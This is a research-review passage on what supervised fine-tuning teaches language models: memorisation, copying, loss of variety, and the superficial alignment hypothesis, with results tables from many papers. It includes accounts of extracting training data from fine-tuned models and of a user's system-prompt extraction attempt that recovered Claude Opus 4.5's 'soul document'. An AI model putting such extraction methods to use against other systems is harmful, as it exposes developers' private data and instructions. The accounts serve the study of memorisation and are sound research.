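All this assumes that the model learns the distribution behind the data, but most fine-tuning sets contain only one response to each prompt. In such a set, the red-wine question has a single answer. The training loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of one, which means copying it word for word. Real training stops well short of this point, but further epochs on the same examples move the model towards it.

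### The training response as the only rewarded answer

*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rewrites supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning, and the same preference for exact copies appears in that form. Reinforcement learning moves the weights along r(y) ∇log p(y | x), where r(y) is the reward for a sampled response y and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in weight space that increases a quantity fastest. Supervised fine-tuning does no sampling and instead moves the weights along ∇log p(y* | x), where y* is the training response.

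Wu and colleagues first write this direction as a sum over all possible responses, using an indicator 1[y = y*] that equals one for the training response and zero for any other text. They then multiply and divide by the model's own probability:

∇log p(y* | x) = Σ 1[y = y*] ∇log p(y | x)

= Σ p(y | x) · (1[y = y*] / p(y | x)) · ∇log p(y | x)

The last line is an average over responses sampled from the model, just as in reinforcement learning, with this reward:

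r(y) = 1[y = y*] / p(y | x)

The implicit reward is zero unless a response matches the training response exactly, so a correct paraphrase gets the same reward as nonsense. The reward for a match is inversely proportional to the probability the model assigns to that response. If the model would produce the training response once in a thousand attempts, the reward is 1,000.

Wu and colleagues argue that these large rewards produce excessively large gradients, make training unstable and lead the model to overfit rare exact matches. The algebra is correct, but it supports only part of this argument. A reward of 1,000 that arrives once in a thousand samples averages one per sample, and supervised fine-tuning trains on the example directly instead of waiting for the model to sample it. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to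 a token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. Its size is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token, so it cannot exceed one. The gradient is still largest for the tokens the model considered least likely, which often include the incidental wording of an example.

### Reweighting the loss

In Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), Wu and colleagues cancel the implicit 1/p by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability, which they treat as a constant when calculating the gradient. The push on the token's logit becomes p(1 − p). For a token at 90%, the push falls only from 0.10 to 0.09. For a token at 1%, it falls from 0.99 to about 0.01, so the model learns little from tokens to which it assigned low probability.

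They trained five models on 100,000 maths problems with worked solutions and tested them on five maths benchmarks, averaging over 16 runs at temperature 1. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Standard loss | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
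| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |

Standard fine-tuning made a model worse on some of the harder tests. On Olympiad problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell from 15.9% to 12.6% with standard fine-tuning but rose to 27.1% with DFT. The weighting has to apply to individual tokens. When Wu and colleagues instead weighted each response by its total probability, which is tiny for a long text, the same model learned almost nothing and averaged 15.8% across the benchmarks.

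DFT did worse than standard fine-tuning on factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia, standard fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. The model assigns low probability to the tokens of a fact it doesn't know, so DFT gives them little weight.

Li and colleagues found the same dependence on what the model already knows when they compared the standard loss with one essentially equivalent to DFT. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math 7B gave the tokens of the maths solutions an average probability of 0.81, and on maths the reweighted loss scored 36.5% against 22.7% for the standard loss. On medical questions, where the average probability was about 0.5, the two losses performed about equally. On puzzles made of letters drawn in text characters, where it was about 0.01, the standard loss did better. In a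 further maths test, they kept the standard loss but skipped every token with a probability below 20%. The Qwen model then scored 38.2%, so fitting the least likely tokens seems to have caused most of the standard loss's shortfall in maths.

These experiments measured accuracy, not copying, so they are only indirect evidence about reproduction. Wu and colleagues also examined how token probabilities changed on the training set. The standard loss mainly raised the lowest probabilities, while DFT raised some tokens and lowered others. The tokens that DFT left least probable were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". A model that hasn't fitted these tokens is less likely to recite a whole solution exactly.

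But DFT would make a common phrase more frequent. Suppose 60% of examples open with "Great question!" and the model gives that phrase probability p. Under the standard loss, each of those examples raises the phrase's logit by 1 − p and each of the others lowers it by p, so p settles at 60%. Under DFT, every example raises or lowers the logit by the same amount, p(1 − p), so the majority keeps raising the phrase's probability towards 100%.

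Two later papers report a drift that fits this calculation. *PriFT* (2026) reports that DFT moved a model further from its pretrained predictions than standard fine-tuning did, and pushed already likely tokens closer to certainty. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that DFT models move progressively further from their starting distribution, which destabilises training. Changing the loss can therefore change which patterns a model repeats without making it repeat less overall.

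### How one example affects the answer to another question

The loss formula describes the best model but not how training gets there. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, examine a single training step. They ask how an update on one example, x_u with response y_u, changes the model's predictions for another prompt, x_o. For a small learning rate η, the change is approximately a product of three terms:

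change in log p(y | x_o) ≈ −η · A(x_o) · K(x_o, x_u) · G(x_u, y_u)

G is the gap between the model's prediction and the training example. For each token in the vocabulary, it is the probability the model gave that token, minus one if the token is correct. At "Blot the stain with", the model gave the correct token, "cold", a probability of 20%, so its gap is −0.80. It gave "a" 30%, so the gap there is +0.30. The minus sign in the formula reverses these, so the step pushes "cold" up and "a" down. As the model learns the example, the gap shrinks and the push weakens.

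K measures how similar the two examples are for this model. It consists of dot products between the gradients of their logits, so it is large when the weight changes that affect one example also affect the other. Barbero and colleagues relied on a similar overlap when they speculated about why models reproduce training questions. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), demonstrates the effect with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. One training step on an image of a 4 also made the network more likely to label an image of a 9 as a 4. It had almost no effect on an image of a 0, which looks less like a 4.

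A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. Because probabilities must sum to one, a token becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average across all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Suppose "salt" has a probability of 10%, and a step raises its logit by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. Its log-probability rises by about 0.9, and that of every other token falls by about 0.1.

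A response contains many tokens, so Ren and Sutherland add up the effects of all its positions. The formula then gives one reason why training on the answer to question B can make that answer more probable for question A. Suppose B asks about red wine on wool and A asks about candle wax on a tablecloth. The prompts share a chat template and a topic. If both answers already contain "cover it with", the contexts for the next word are even more alike. K is therefore likely to be large, and a training step that makes "salt" more probable in the wine answer also makes it more probable in the wax answer. Training on a correct answer about wax would counteract this, but the data may not include one.

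### Ren and Sutherland's experiments

Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Qwen 1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They used 5,000 examples from each of two collections of prompts and preferred responses, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they prepared up to 14 kinds of response and tracked the probability the model assigned to each kind during training.

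The correct training response became steadily more probable, while the probability of its paraphrases rose at first and then fell. Ren explains that paraphrases gain probability early in training because they resemble the training response, but that the gap term later shrinks and this gain becomes too small to offset the probability they lose to the exact wording. Random rearrangements of the response's words became less probable throughout. The paraphrase results are the most direct support here for the view that the loss favours copies, since longer training moved probability from paraphrases towards the exact wording.

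The researchers also paired each prompt with a response to a different training question. The probability of these mismatched responses rose throughout training, though more slowly than that of the correct ones. As a held-out baseline, the researchers paired the same prompts with preferred responses from the test set, which the model had never trained on. The probability of these responses rose and then fell, even though they were also well-written answers to other questions.

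Ren and Sutherland hypothesize that this could explain some hallucinations, in which a model uses phrases or facts from the answer to question B when answering question A. Ren's thesis gives the example of a model that imports a function called "fscore" from a Python library that has no such function. The model may have taken the word from forum posts, which use it informally when discussing the library's F1 score.

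Ren and Sutherland's experiments don't test that last step. They tracked the log-probability of complete responses, and a mismatched response can become a billion times more probable and still be too unlikely to appear in practice. A borrowed phrase is much shorter and could appear sooner, but Ren and Sutherland did not count borrowed phrases in the models' answers. Sun and colleagues came closer to a direct demonstration when they found that training on a single text led a model to apply "vermilion" to sand and human skin.

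### Loss of variety in real models

An ideal model would be exactly as varied as its data, but fine-tuned models often seem less varied. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a study from the research group EleutherAI, mentions the common observation that ChatGPT seems to know only a handful of jokes.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the effect on six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions and responses, then generated several responses to each test prompt and measured how many words and phrases these shared. Their measure, Self-BLEU, runs from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean less variety. The results for short instructions were:

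| Model | Before fine-tuning | Standard loss | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B | 12.7 | 44.5 | 29.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.9 | 45.0 | 29.0 |
| Pythia 12B | 8.4 | 35.9 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2 | 44.5 | 28.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 31.5 | 44.9 | 29.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 17.6 | 46.6 | 28.9 |

On a second set of prompts, where the task was to continue short stories, overlap roughly doubled in most models. The exception was Qwen 3, where it fell from 24.9 to 22.3. That model had already been through post-training and produced step-by-step reasoning even without a chat template, so its starting score isn't that of a true base model.

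According to Klypa and Cherednichenko, models lose variety because fine-tuning erodes what they learned in pretraining and because they neglect rare patterns in the fine-tuning data. If 600 of 1,000 household tips open with "Great question!" and 20 open with a joke, the model trains on the praise thirty times as often. After a short run it may have learned to use the praise often but hardly learned to open with a joke, although the ideal model would do so 2% of the time.

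Their evidence for the second cause is the focal loss, which multiplies each token's loss by (1 − p) raised to some power, so tokens the model already predicts well count for less. As the table shows, it restored much of the variety and lowered quality only slightly. This is the reverse of DFT, which reduces the weight of unlikely tokens. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Unusual wording adds little to a maths solution, but a set of stories with the same plot is a failure even if each one is well written.

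However, the focal loss is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because it would add variety even to a model that had learned the data perfectly. With the power set to 2, the model with the lowest focal loss would use the 60% phrase only about 54% of the time. GEM, an earlier method from *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), has a similar effect. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM amounts to fitting the data with a sharpened version of the model's probabilities. If the sharpening corresponds to temperature 0.5, the ideal model uses the phrase 60% of the time at that temperature but 55% of the time at temperature 1. Both methods would therefore increase variety whether or not the standard loss had neglected anything.

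The comparison with the untuned model is also a poor measure of how far the fine-tuned one departs from its data. Base models often go off topic, and off-topic responses share few words. After fine-tuning, quality scores on the short instructions rose from 2.6–3.9 out of 5 to 3.8–4.3, so some of the extra overlap probably comes from the models answering the question. If the Alpaca responses are uniform, an ideal model would be uniform too.

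### Comparing a model's variety with its data

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) avoid this problem in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* by comparing models with the data directly. They measure the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical. For the choice with a 60% majority, it is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. They prove that the model's collision probability can differ from the data's by at most the square root of the KL divergence, so the model's variety must approach the data's as the loss approaches its minimum.

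A model trained on limited data can be too varied or not varied enough. Suppose that two training runs on different samples give the phrase probabilities of 50% and 70%, and the true probability is their average, 60%. Their collision probabilities are 0.50 and 0.58, which average 0.54, higher than the true value of 0.52. Random error in training therefore tends to reduce variety. A model can still be too varied if it starts out that way and hasn't yet learned which responses are common.

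In one experiment, Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on answers to three large social surveys. Before training, three of the four had typical collision rates between 1.6 and 2.9 times those of the human respondents. With enough training data, all four came close to the human level on all three surveys. In another experiment, the models wrote solutions to programming problems, and the researchers compared the structure of the programs. The models' collision rates began between 0.74 and 1.64 times the human level, and training moved them closer to that level whether they started above or below it.

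These results count against the idea that the standard loss always makes a model repetitive. They come from data with many people's answers to the same question, so the model can learn how much the answers vary. An instruction dataset with one response per prompt contains much less information about this variation, which may explain why Klypa and Cherednichenko found such a large drop in variety with the same loss function.

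### Why some examples return and others do not

The ideal model matches the data's frequencies on prompts like those in the data, but the loss doesn't determine how it responds to other prompts. Two models could fit the household tips equally well, yet only one might open its answers to legal questions with "Great question!" Ren and Sutherland's similarity term describes such transfer, but a researcher has to measure it for each model.

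The loss also doesn't explain which examples a user could recover. In the small LoRA runs described earlier, the final training loss was about 1 per token, or a typical token probability of 37%. A fifty-token response of such tokens would appear in full less than once in 10²¹ attempts. Any examples that can be extracted from a model like this must therefore be far from average.

Repetition explains some of the difference, because each extra copy of an example adds another update in the same direction. The gap term may also favour unusual examples, whose surprising tokens produce the largest updates. But later training on other examples can undo these updates, and we cannot tell from the loss formula which ones will last.

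Suppose two models are trained on the same hundred responses of fifty tokens each. The first has a loss of 1 per token on every response. The second has a loss of 0.01 per token on ten responses and 1.11 on the other ninety, so the two models have the same average loss. The first model will almost never reproduce a training response, while the second, given the right prompt at temperature 1, will reproduce any of its ten low-loss responses about 61% of the time.

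## The view that models store individual training examples

According to the storage account, a fine-tuned model fits most of its training examples only loosely, but its weights store enough detail about a few that it can reproduce them. It does so when a prompt resembles the start of one of those examples.

A training example counts as stored if its particular wording stays much more probable than general knowledge of the subject would make it. The weights don't contain a list of texts. Each training step changes many weights at once, and later steps change the same weights again. Arbitrary details, such as a random six-digit number, give the clearest evidence of storage because a model can't work them out from general patterns. If the model ranks the number from its training data above the 999,999 alternatives, its weights must contain something about the text in which that number appeared.

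Lack of space probably doesn't limit the storage of individual examples much. If LoRA adapters can store the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a single pair of thin matrices with 65,536 entries could hold about 2,500 texts the size of the 92-bit household response, and an adapter contains many such pairs. Proponents of the storage view therefore have to explain why models don't reproduce most of their training examples.

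### Repetition and rarity

Repetition makes storage more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*, planted 50 copies of the sentence "the secret number is 940955" in the fine-tuning data of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They then ranked the planted number against all other six-digit numbers by the probability the model gave each, and calculated its exposure:

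exposure = log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(rank)

At rank 1 the exposure is about 20, and an attacker can reliably extract the number. A number the model never trained on would average about 1.4. The researchers ran the test on Wikipedia articles, newspaper text and Enron emails. With full fine-tuning, the exposure was 1.3 and 1.4 on two of these datasets, so the number ranked about where it would by chance, even after the model trained on fifty copies of it. On the remaining dataset the exposure was 7.0, or roughly 7,700th place out of a million.

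A model can reproduce a rare detail only by storing something from the example that contains it, but rarity also makes a lasting trace less likely. If one household tip recommends a cleaner called Zolvex, nothing else in the data helps the model predict that name. This is why unusual texts scored high in Zhang and colleagues' retraining experiments, while notices written from a template scored low. But the tip supplies only one update per epoch towards "Zolvex", while 600 tips supply updates towards "Great question!" Barbero and colleagues found that SFT examples with several close versions reappeared more often, which may reflect storage of what the versions share rather than of any one version.

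### Full fine-tuning, adapters and the output layer

Which weights are trained also matters. Besides updating all of GPT-2's weights, Mireshghallah and colleagues tried training only its output layer, which converts the model's last internal vector into a score for each token. They also tried inserting small modules called adapters, an older relative of LoRA, into the existing layers and training only those.

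They measured memorisation with a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a text was in the training data. The attack divides the text's probability under the original GPT-2 by its probability under the fine-tuned model, so a low ratio means that fine-tuning made the text much more probable. They set the threshold so that at most 10% of unseen texts fell below it, then counted how many training texts did. These are the results for Wikipedia, at points in training where the models predicted new text about equally well:

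| Part of the model trained | Weights trained | Training texts identified |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 38.6 million | 81.6% |
| Whole model | 124.4 million | 19.2% |
| One of the twelve layers | 7.1 million | 20.8–22.6% |
| Larger adapters | 7.1 million | 16.8% |
| Smaller adapters | 0.9 million | 15.2% |

A model that had memorised nothing would score about 10%. Training the whole model changed three times as many weights as training only the output layer, yet left far fewer texts identifiable, so the number of trained weights can't explain the ranking. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that the location of the trained weights also matters, because the output layer is where the model predicts the next word. With all other layers frozen, training may be able to do little more than raise the probability of particular words in particular contexts.

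The ranking was different for the planted number. On two of the three datasets, its exposure was higher with the larger adapters (14.5 and 12.4) than with the output layer (10.8 and 12.0). An exposure of 14.5 means the number ranked about 42nd out of a million. The smaller adapters had the lowest exposure on every dataset, so an adapter's size seems to matter more than whether one is used.

With every method, the attack identified more and more training texts while performance on new text stayed level. A developer who stops training only when that performance starts to fall will therefore stop too late to prevent much of the memorisation. However, the experiments used a small model and plain text, and an attack that recognises a text doesn't show that the model would recite it.

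Later work extended the comparison to methods that train added prompt vectors and leave the original weights unchanged. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these prompt-based methods performed competitively and were less vulnerable to membership inference. Larger models memorised considerably more when training changed their weights, but model size made little difference with prompt-based methods. Both results fit the storage account, since prompt vectors have far less room to store individual texts than a large model's weights.

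### Differences between tasks

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, found that the task also makes a large difference. They fine-tuned T5-base, a Google model with 220 million parameters, on five tasks and tested for text from the inputs, such as the article to summarise or the patient's question, and not from the responses. They gave the model the start of 10,000 training inputs, usually fifty tokens, without any instruction. A plagiarism detector then compared its output with the remaining text of all these inputs. These are the shares of outputs with a match:

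| Task | All matches, before → after fine-tuning | Exact copies, before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 13.98% → 22.33% | 3.58% → 4.23% |
| Medical dialogue | 1.60% → 8.27% | 0.03% → 0.02% |
| Classifying film reviews | 0.78% → 0.80% | 0.05% → 0.04% |
| Answering questions about a passage | 0.08% → 0.15% | 0.02% → 0.04% |
| Translation | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

To rule out differences between datasets, Zeng and colleagues trained two models on the same clothing reviews, one to summarise them and one to classify them as positive or negative. The summarising model again memorised more. In models from 60 million to 3 billion parameters, memorisation rose with size for summarisation and dialogue but stayed low for classification and question answering. Repeating the training data also increased memorisation only on some tasks. In medical dialogue, the memorisation rate was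 1.6% after one epoch, no higher than before fine-tuning, and 8.3% after ten, while in classification it stayed at 0.8%.

One explanation is that a model memorises more of an input when the task requires more information from it. A few words can settle whether a film review is positive, but a summary has to cover the whole article. A simplified linear model illustrates this. It treats a text of D tokens, each represented by d numbers, as a combination of a smaller grid of k × K hidden features. Classification outputs a single score, so the model has to learn only d + D numbers. Summarisation outputs all the hidden features, so the model has to learn dk + DK numbers. With d = 768, D = 512 and k = K = 100, the totals are 1,280 for classification and 128,000 for summarisation.

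Zeng and colleagues also looked at attention scores, which indicate how much the model draws on each input token when producing each output token. The scores were spread across the whole input for summarisation and dialogue, but concentrated on a few tokens for classification and question answering. The model showed similar patterns before fine-tuning, so a developer might be able to predict which tasks will lead to more memorisation.

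The linear model explains how much of an input the task requires, but not why the input stays in the weights. The 128,000 numbers describe a general way of extracting features from any article. A simpler possible explanation is that a summary has many more tokens than a one-word label and repeats much of the article's wording, so training on it raises the article's probability more. The test may also exaggerate the gap, because a model trained to output "positive" or a German sentence has little opportunity to output English training text, whatever its weights contain.

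Most of the additional matches were also paraphrases, which account for 7.7 of the 8.4 percentage points gained in summarisation and 6.3 of the 6.7 in dialogue. The detector accepted a match with any training input, and patients often describe the same symptoms, so a model that had only learned to write like a patient would also match more often. The results show that tasks differ in how closely the model's output resembles its training inputs, but they are weaker evidence that the model stored particular inputs.

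### What an outsider can recover

Most people who use a fine-tuned model can't examine its weights. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested how much SFT data an attacker without that access could recover by comparing the fine-tuned model with a base model. They assumed that the attacker can see the model's answers and their token probabilities, has a reasonably good base model, and knows at least part of each instruction or response. Thirteen of the 14 model providers they checked supplied token probabilities or planned to.

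As a preliminary test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on AlpacaGPT4, a popular instruction dataset, and asked it 10,000 of the training questions directly. None of the answers exactly matched the training response. They also scored the answers with BLEU, which measures shared words and phrases on a scale from 0 to 1. About 80% of the answers scored below 0.2, and 1.5% scored above 0.9.

The model still predicted the training responses well one token at a time. When Li, Wu and colleagues supplied the correct preceding tokens, its top choice for the next token was correct 83% of the time in a sample of 100 responses. This accuracy is compatible with the lack of exact copies. If errors fell at random, a model with 83% accuracy would get about five tokens into a response before its first error, and would complete fifty tokens without an error only about once in 11,000 responses. After an early error,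 the rest of the answer can diverge from the training response.

Li, Wu and colleagues conclude that the model retains its SFT data. The 83% figure alone doesn't show this, because a base model also predicts much ordinary text correctly when given the actual preceding tokens.

For their main experiment, they fully fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, one on 3,000 programming examples and one on 3,000 maths examples. The table gives the average BLEU similarity between the recovered text and the original:

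| What the attacker knew | Direct questions | Comparison with base model |
|---|---|---|
| Programming: whole instruction | 0.651 | 0.676 |
| Programming: a quarter of the instruction's words | 0.569 | 0.614 |
| Maths: whole instruction | 0.390 | 0.445 |
| Maths: a quarter of the instruction's words | 0.227 | 0.296 |
| Programming: whole response, to recover the instruction | 0.388 | 0.433 |
| Maths: whole response, to recover the instruction | 0.181 | 0.227 |

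Comparison with a base model helped in every case, but only modestly. The attacker didn't need the exact base model the developer had used. In a smaller test on maths, Google's Gemma 7B worked almost as well as the true base model, with a similarity of 0.463 against 0.465. Recovering an instruction from its response was harder than the reverse, since many questions can have the same answer.

Some of this similarity would probably exist even if the model stored no training examples. One recovered answer, a stopwatch program, scored 0.81 for similarity to the training response, but a competent coding model might write a similar program for the same instruction without having trained on that example.

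Li, Wu and colleagues also tried 10,000 prompts of random web text and 10,000 that repeated a single word. Up to 3.2% of the outputs shared 25 consecutive tokens with a training example, but most of these were lists of answer options such as "(a) 15 (b) 16", and a manual check found no real matches. Barbero and colleagues recovered much more from OLMo 2 by prompting it with only the opening of its chat template, so a prompt may need to match the format of the training data even if it shares none of the content.

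### The Claude Opus 4.5 "soul document"

A commercial model has reproduced a much longer text. In late 2025, Richard Weiss was trying to extract the system prompt (the developer's instructions for a conversation) of Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.5. Some outputs referred to a section called "soul_overview", and Weiss then recovered a document of about 14,000 tokens on the character and values that Anthropic wanted the model to have. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (2025), by the software developer Simon Willison, quotes Weiss's account, in which he regenerated one response ten times and the only difference was a missing parenthetical remark.

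Identical reruns are weak evidence on their own, because a model that samples with little randomness will also repeat a text it has invented. Weiss gives better evidence in later comments. Some sections came out word for word even when the preceding context was different. Part of the first sentence varied a lot, but this usually didn't affect the rest of the paragraph. Twenty parallel attempts to continue the document past its apparent end produced different text.

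Such consistency requires very high probabilities. For a 1,000-token passage to come out identically half the time at temperature 1, its tokens must have an average probability of about 99.93%, compared with about 37% in the small LoRA runs described earlier. However, according to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character*, Weiss had several instances of the model reconstruct the full document collectively, rather than getting it from a single recitation.

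Amanda Askell, an ethicist at Anthropic, then confirmed that the text was based on a real document. Willison quotes her as writing that "we did train Claude on it, including in SL" (supervised learning). She added that the extracted versions were not always completely accurate but that most were "pretty faithful" to the original.

On 21 January 2026, Anthropic published a full constitution for Claude. At over 35,000 tokens (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*), it is more than twice as long as the text that Weiss recovered. Askell had said in December that Anthropic was still revising the document, and the company describes the published text as new. Differences between the two texts could therefore be either recovery errors or later edits.

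The case is strong evidence that a large model can store a long text in its weights, but it doesn't show that SFT put the text there. Anthropic has not disclosed how often Opus 4.5 trained on the document or in what form. The company says it uses the constitution at various stages of training, and that Claude writes training data from it, including material meant to help the model learn the constitution. Anthropic has also described training on generated documents about the constitution that resemble ordinary pretraining text. If Opus 4.5 trained on similar material, its training data may have included the same sentences many times outside SFT. Pretraining alone can make a model recite long passages, as it did with *The Da Vinci Code*. A researcher would need a version of the model from just before SFT to isolate the effect of that stage, and Weiss had access only to the finished model.

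### Training examples that models fail to learn

If training stored examples reliably, a fully trained model should do well on its own training set. Xue, Wang and colleagues (ACL 2026) report in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* that models consistently fail on part of it. They turned each training response into a multiple-choice question, with the original response as the right answer and plausible alternatives as wrong ones. Once the training loss had levelled off, they had the model answer each question five times. They counted an example as unlearned if the model chose correctly in fewer than 20% of the runs, which meant in none of the five.

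In tests with Qwen, Llama and OLMo 2 models on ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of the training examples remained unlearned. Xue and colleagues call this the Incomplete Learning Phenomenon and attribute it to five causes:

| Cause | Share of unlearned examples |
|---|---|
| The base model lacks knowledge that the example depends on | 18.7% |
| Later training overwrites what the model learned earlier | 17.4% |
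| The model trains too little on rare or complex patterns | 14.6% |
| Examples in the SFT data contradict each other | 14.1% |
| The example contradicts what the model learned in pretraining | 13.2% |

The shares add up to 78%, so the table leaves about a fifth of the unlearned examples unexplained.

Xue and colleagues tested these causes by trying a remedy for each. Where the base model lacked knowledge, extra epochs hardly helped. On medical questions, training for ten epochs instead of two raised the share of material learned from 65.3% to 66.8%. Further pretraining on background documents, followed by the same SFT, raised it to 82.1%. The results for law, technology and finance were similar. These documents excluded the text of the unlearned examples, so the improvement did not come from seeing the examples again.

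The evidence for overwriting comes from summarisation data. The overlap (ROUGE-L) between the model's summaries and the reference summaries was 0.41 for the first tenth of the training data and 0.61 for the last tenth. When the researchers shuffled the data and gave extra weight to subsets on which accuracy had dropped, the score for the first tenth rose to 0.53. To address contradictions within the data, they removed incorrect examples and placed the remaining conflicting ones in separate batches, which raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 82.3% to 85.1%. Longer training on tasks such as news classification raised the same model's accuracy from 88.2% to 90.1%, so extra epochs can help when the base model already has the knowledge it needs.

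The 15.3% figure doesn't measure how often a model fails to recite its training data. In Li, Wu and colleagues' test, none of the 10,000 responses recited it. A model might give the training response a high probability after the original prompt and still choose the wrong option when the same response appears in a list. It can also choose the right option without having learned the example. Xue and colleagues count an example as learned if the model chooses correctly at least once in five runs. With four options, a model that guessed independently each time would meet that criterion 76% of the time.

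The findings are therefore compatible with storage, but anyone who holds this view has to explain why some examples last and others don't. Later updates can undo earlier ones, especially when two examples contradict each other, so whether an example survives depends partly on what the model trains on afterwards. It also depends on pretraining, because fine-tuning on a response that contradicts what the model already learned has to overcome its existing tendency to give another answer.

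The small effect of extra epochs on missing knowledge is harder to explain, since repetition should strengthen storage. The model may have stored the wording of these examples without being able to use it in a multiple-choice question. The background documents could then have helped by connecting that wording to other knowledge, or they could have taught the model the facts, so that it chose the right option without drawing on the SFT example. One could check this by tracking the probability of the original response over the extra epochs. If it rose while the multiple-choice score stayed level, the model was storing the text without learning to use it.

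## The view that fine-tuning mainly teaches form and style

The third explanation is that fine-tuning mainly teaches form. If so, models should learn a style easily but rarely repeat particular facts or passages from the examples. A fine-tuned model repeats very few of its training responses word for word, but nearly all its answers have the same layout and tone as those responses.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

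*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while alignment (here, the training that turns a model into an assistant) teaches it which formats to use when talking to people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples. Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, and 50 from a collection of standard language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves, often acknowledging the question before answering it. They wanted varied prompts but a uniform style of response, so they rejected forum answers that were short or in the first person.

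On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model fine-tuned on the 52,000 Alpaca examples. When the researchers checked 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, 44 met the requirements of the prompt. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, 16 answers did, so the model could apply the style to unfamiliar tasks.

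The hypothesis predicts these results, but they are a weak test of it. People's preferences depend partly on style, so a model that had learned only style would do well. The ratings also can't show whether the model learned facts from its 750,000 tokens of training text.

### Style without the knowledge

In the same month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that such ratings can be misleading. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks of factual knowledge and programming, the fine-tuned models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse.

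For example, the researchers asked ChatGPT and the imitation model how one family of reinforcement learning algorithms improves on an older method. The imitation model had learned to structure its answer like ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was wrong throughout, while ChatGPT's was mostly correct.

Gudibande and colleagues had more success with a narrower task. They trained a model on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had generated in the style of Natural Questions, and its accuracy on that benchmark quickly approached ChatGPT's. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model learned new facts from these pairs or learned to answer briefly with facts it already knew.

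*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* looked for more direct evidence in the token-shift test. The base model ranked 77.7% of tokens first and another 14.5% second or third. Across three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, including two in which the chat model had been trained with SFT but not RL, only 5% to 7% of tokens were shifted. Many of these were words such as "However", "Here", "Thank" and the "Great" in "Great question". When the chat model named the smallest breed of dog, "Chihuahua" was already the base model's first choice. Shifts were also more common early in an answer. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could write the rest of the answer itself.

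The researchers then tried to produce the same style without training. They gave base models a system prompt and three example exchanges in that style, a method they call URIAL. On 1,000 test instructions, strong base models with this prompt matched or surpassed Mistral 7B after SFT and Llama 2 70B after SFT and RL.

This is good evidence that base models already have the knowledge to answer such questions, but weaker evidence about what SFT does, because SFT could produce the same style and also change what the model knows. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly objects that these studies show how far superficial methods can go but don't measure how much of alignment is superficial.

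### What more examples teach

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argued that the earlier studies had mostly tested chat, where style matters a lot. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on maths, programming, instruction following and questions that require several steps of reasoning. They varied the number of examples from 100 up to 10,000, where the dataset was large enough, and found that performance P grew with the number of examples D according to a power law:

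P ∝ D^(1/b)

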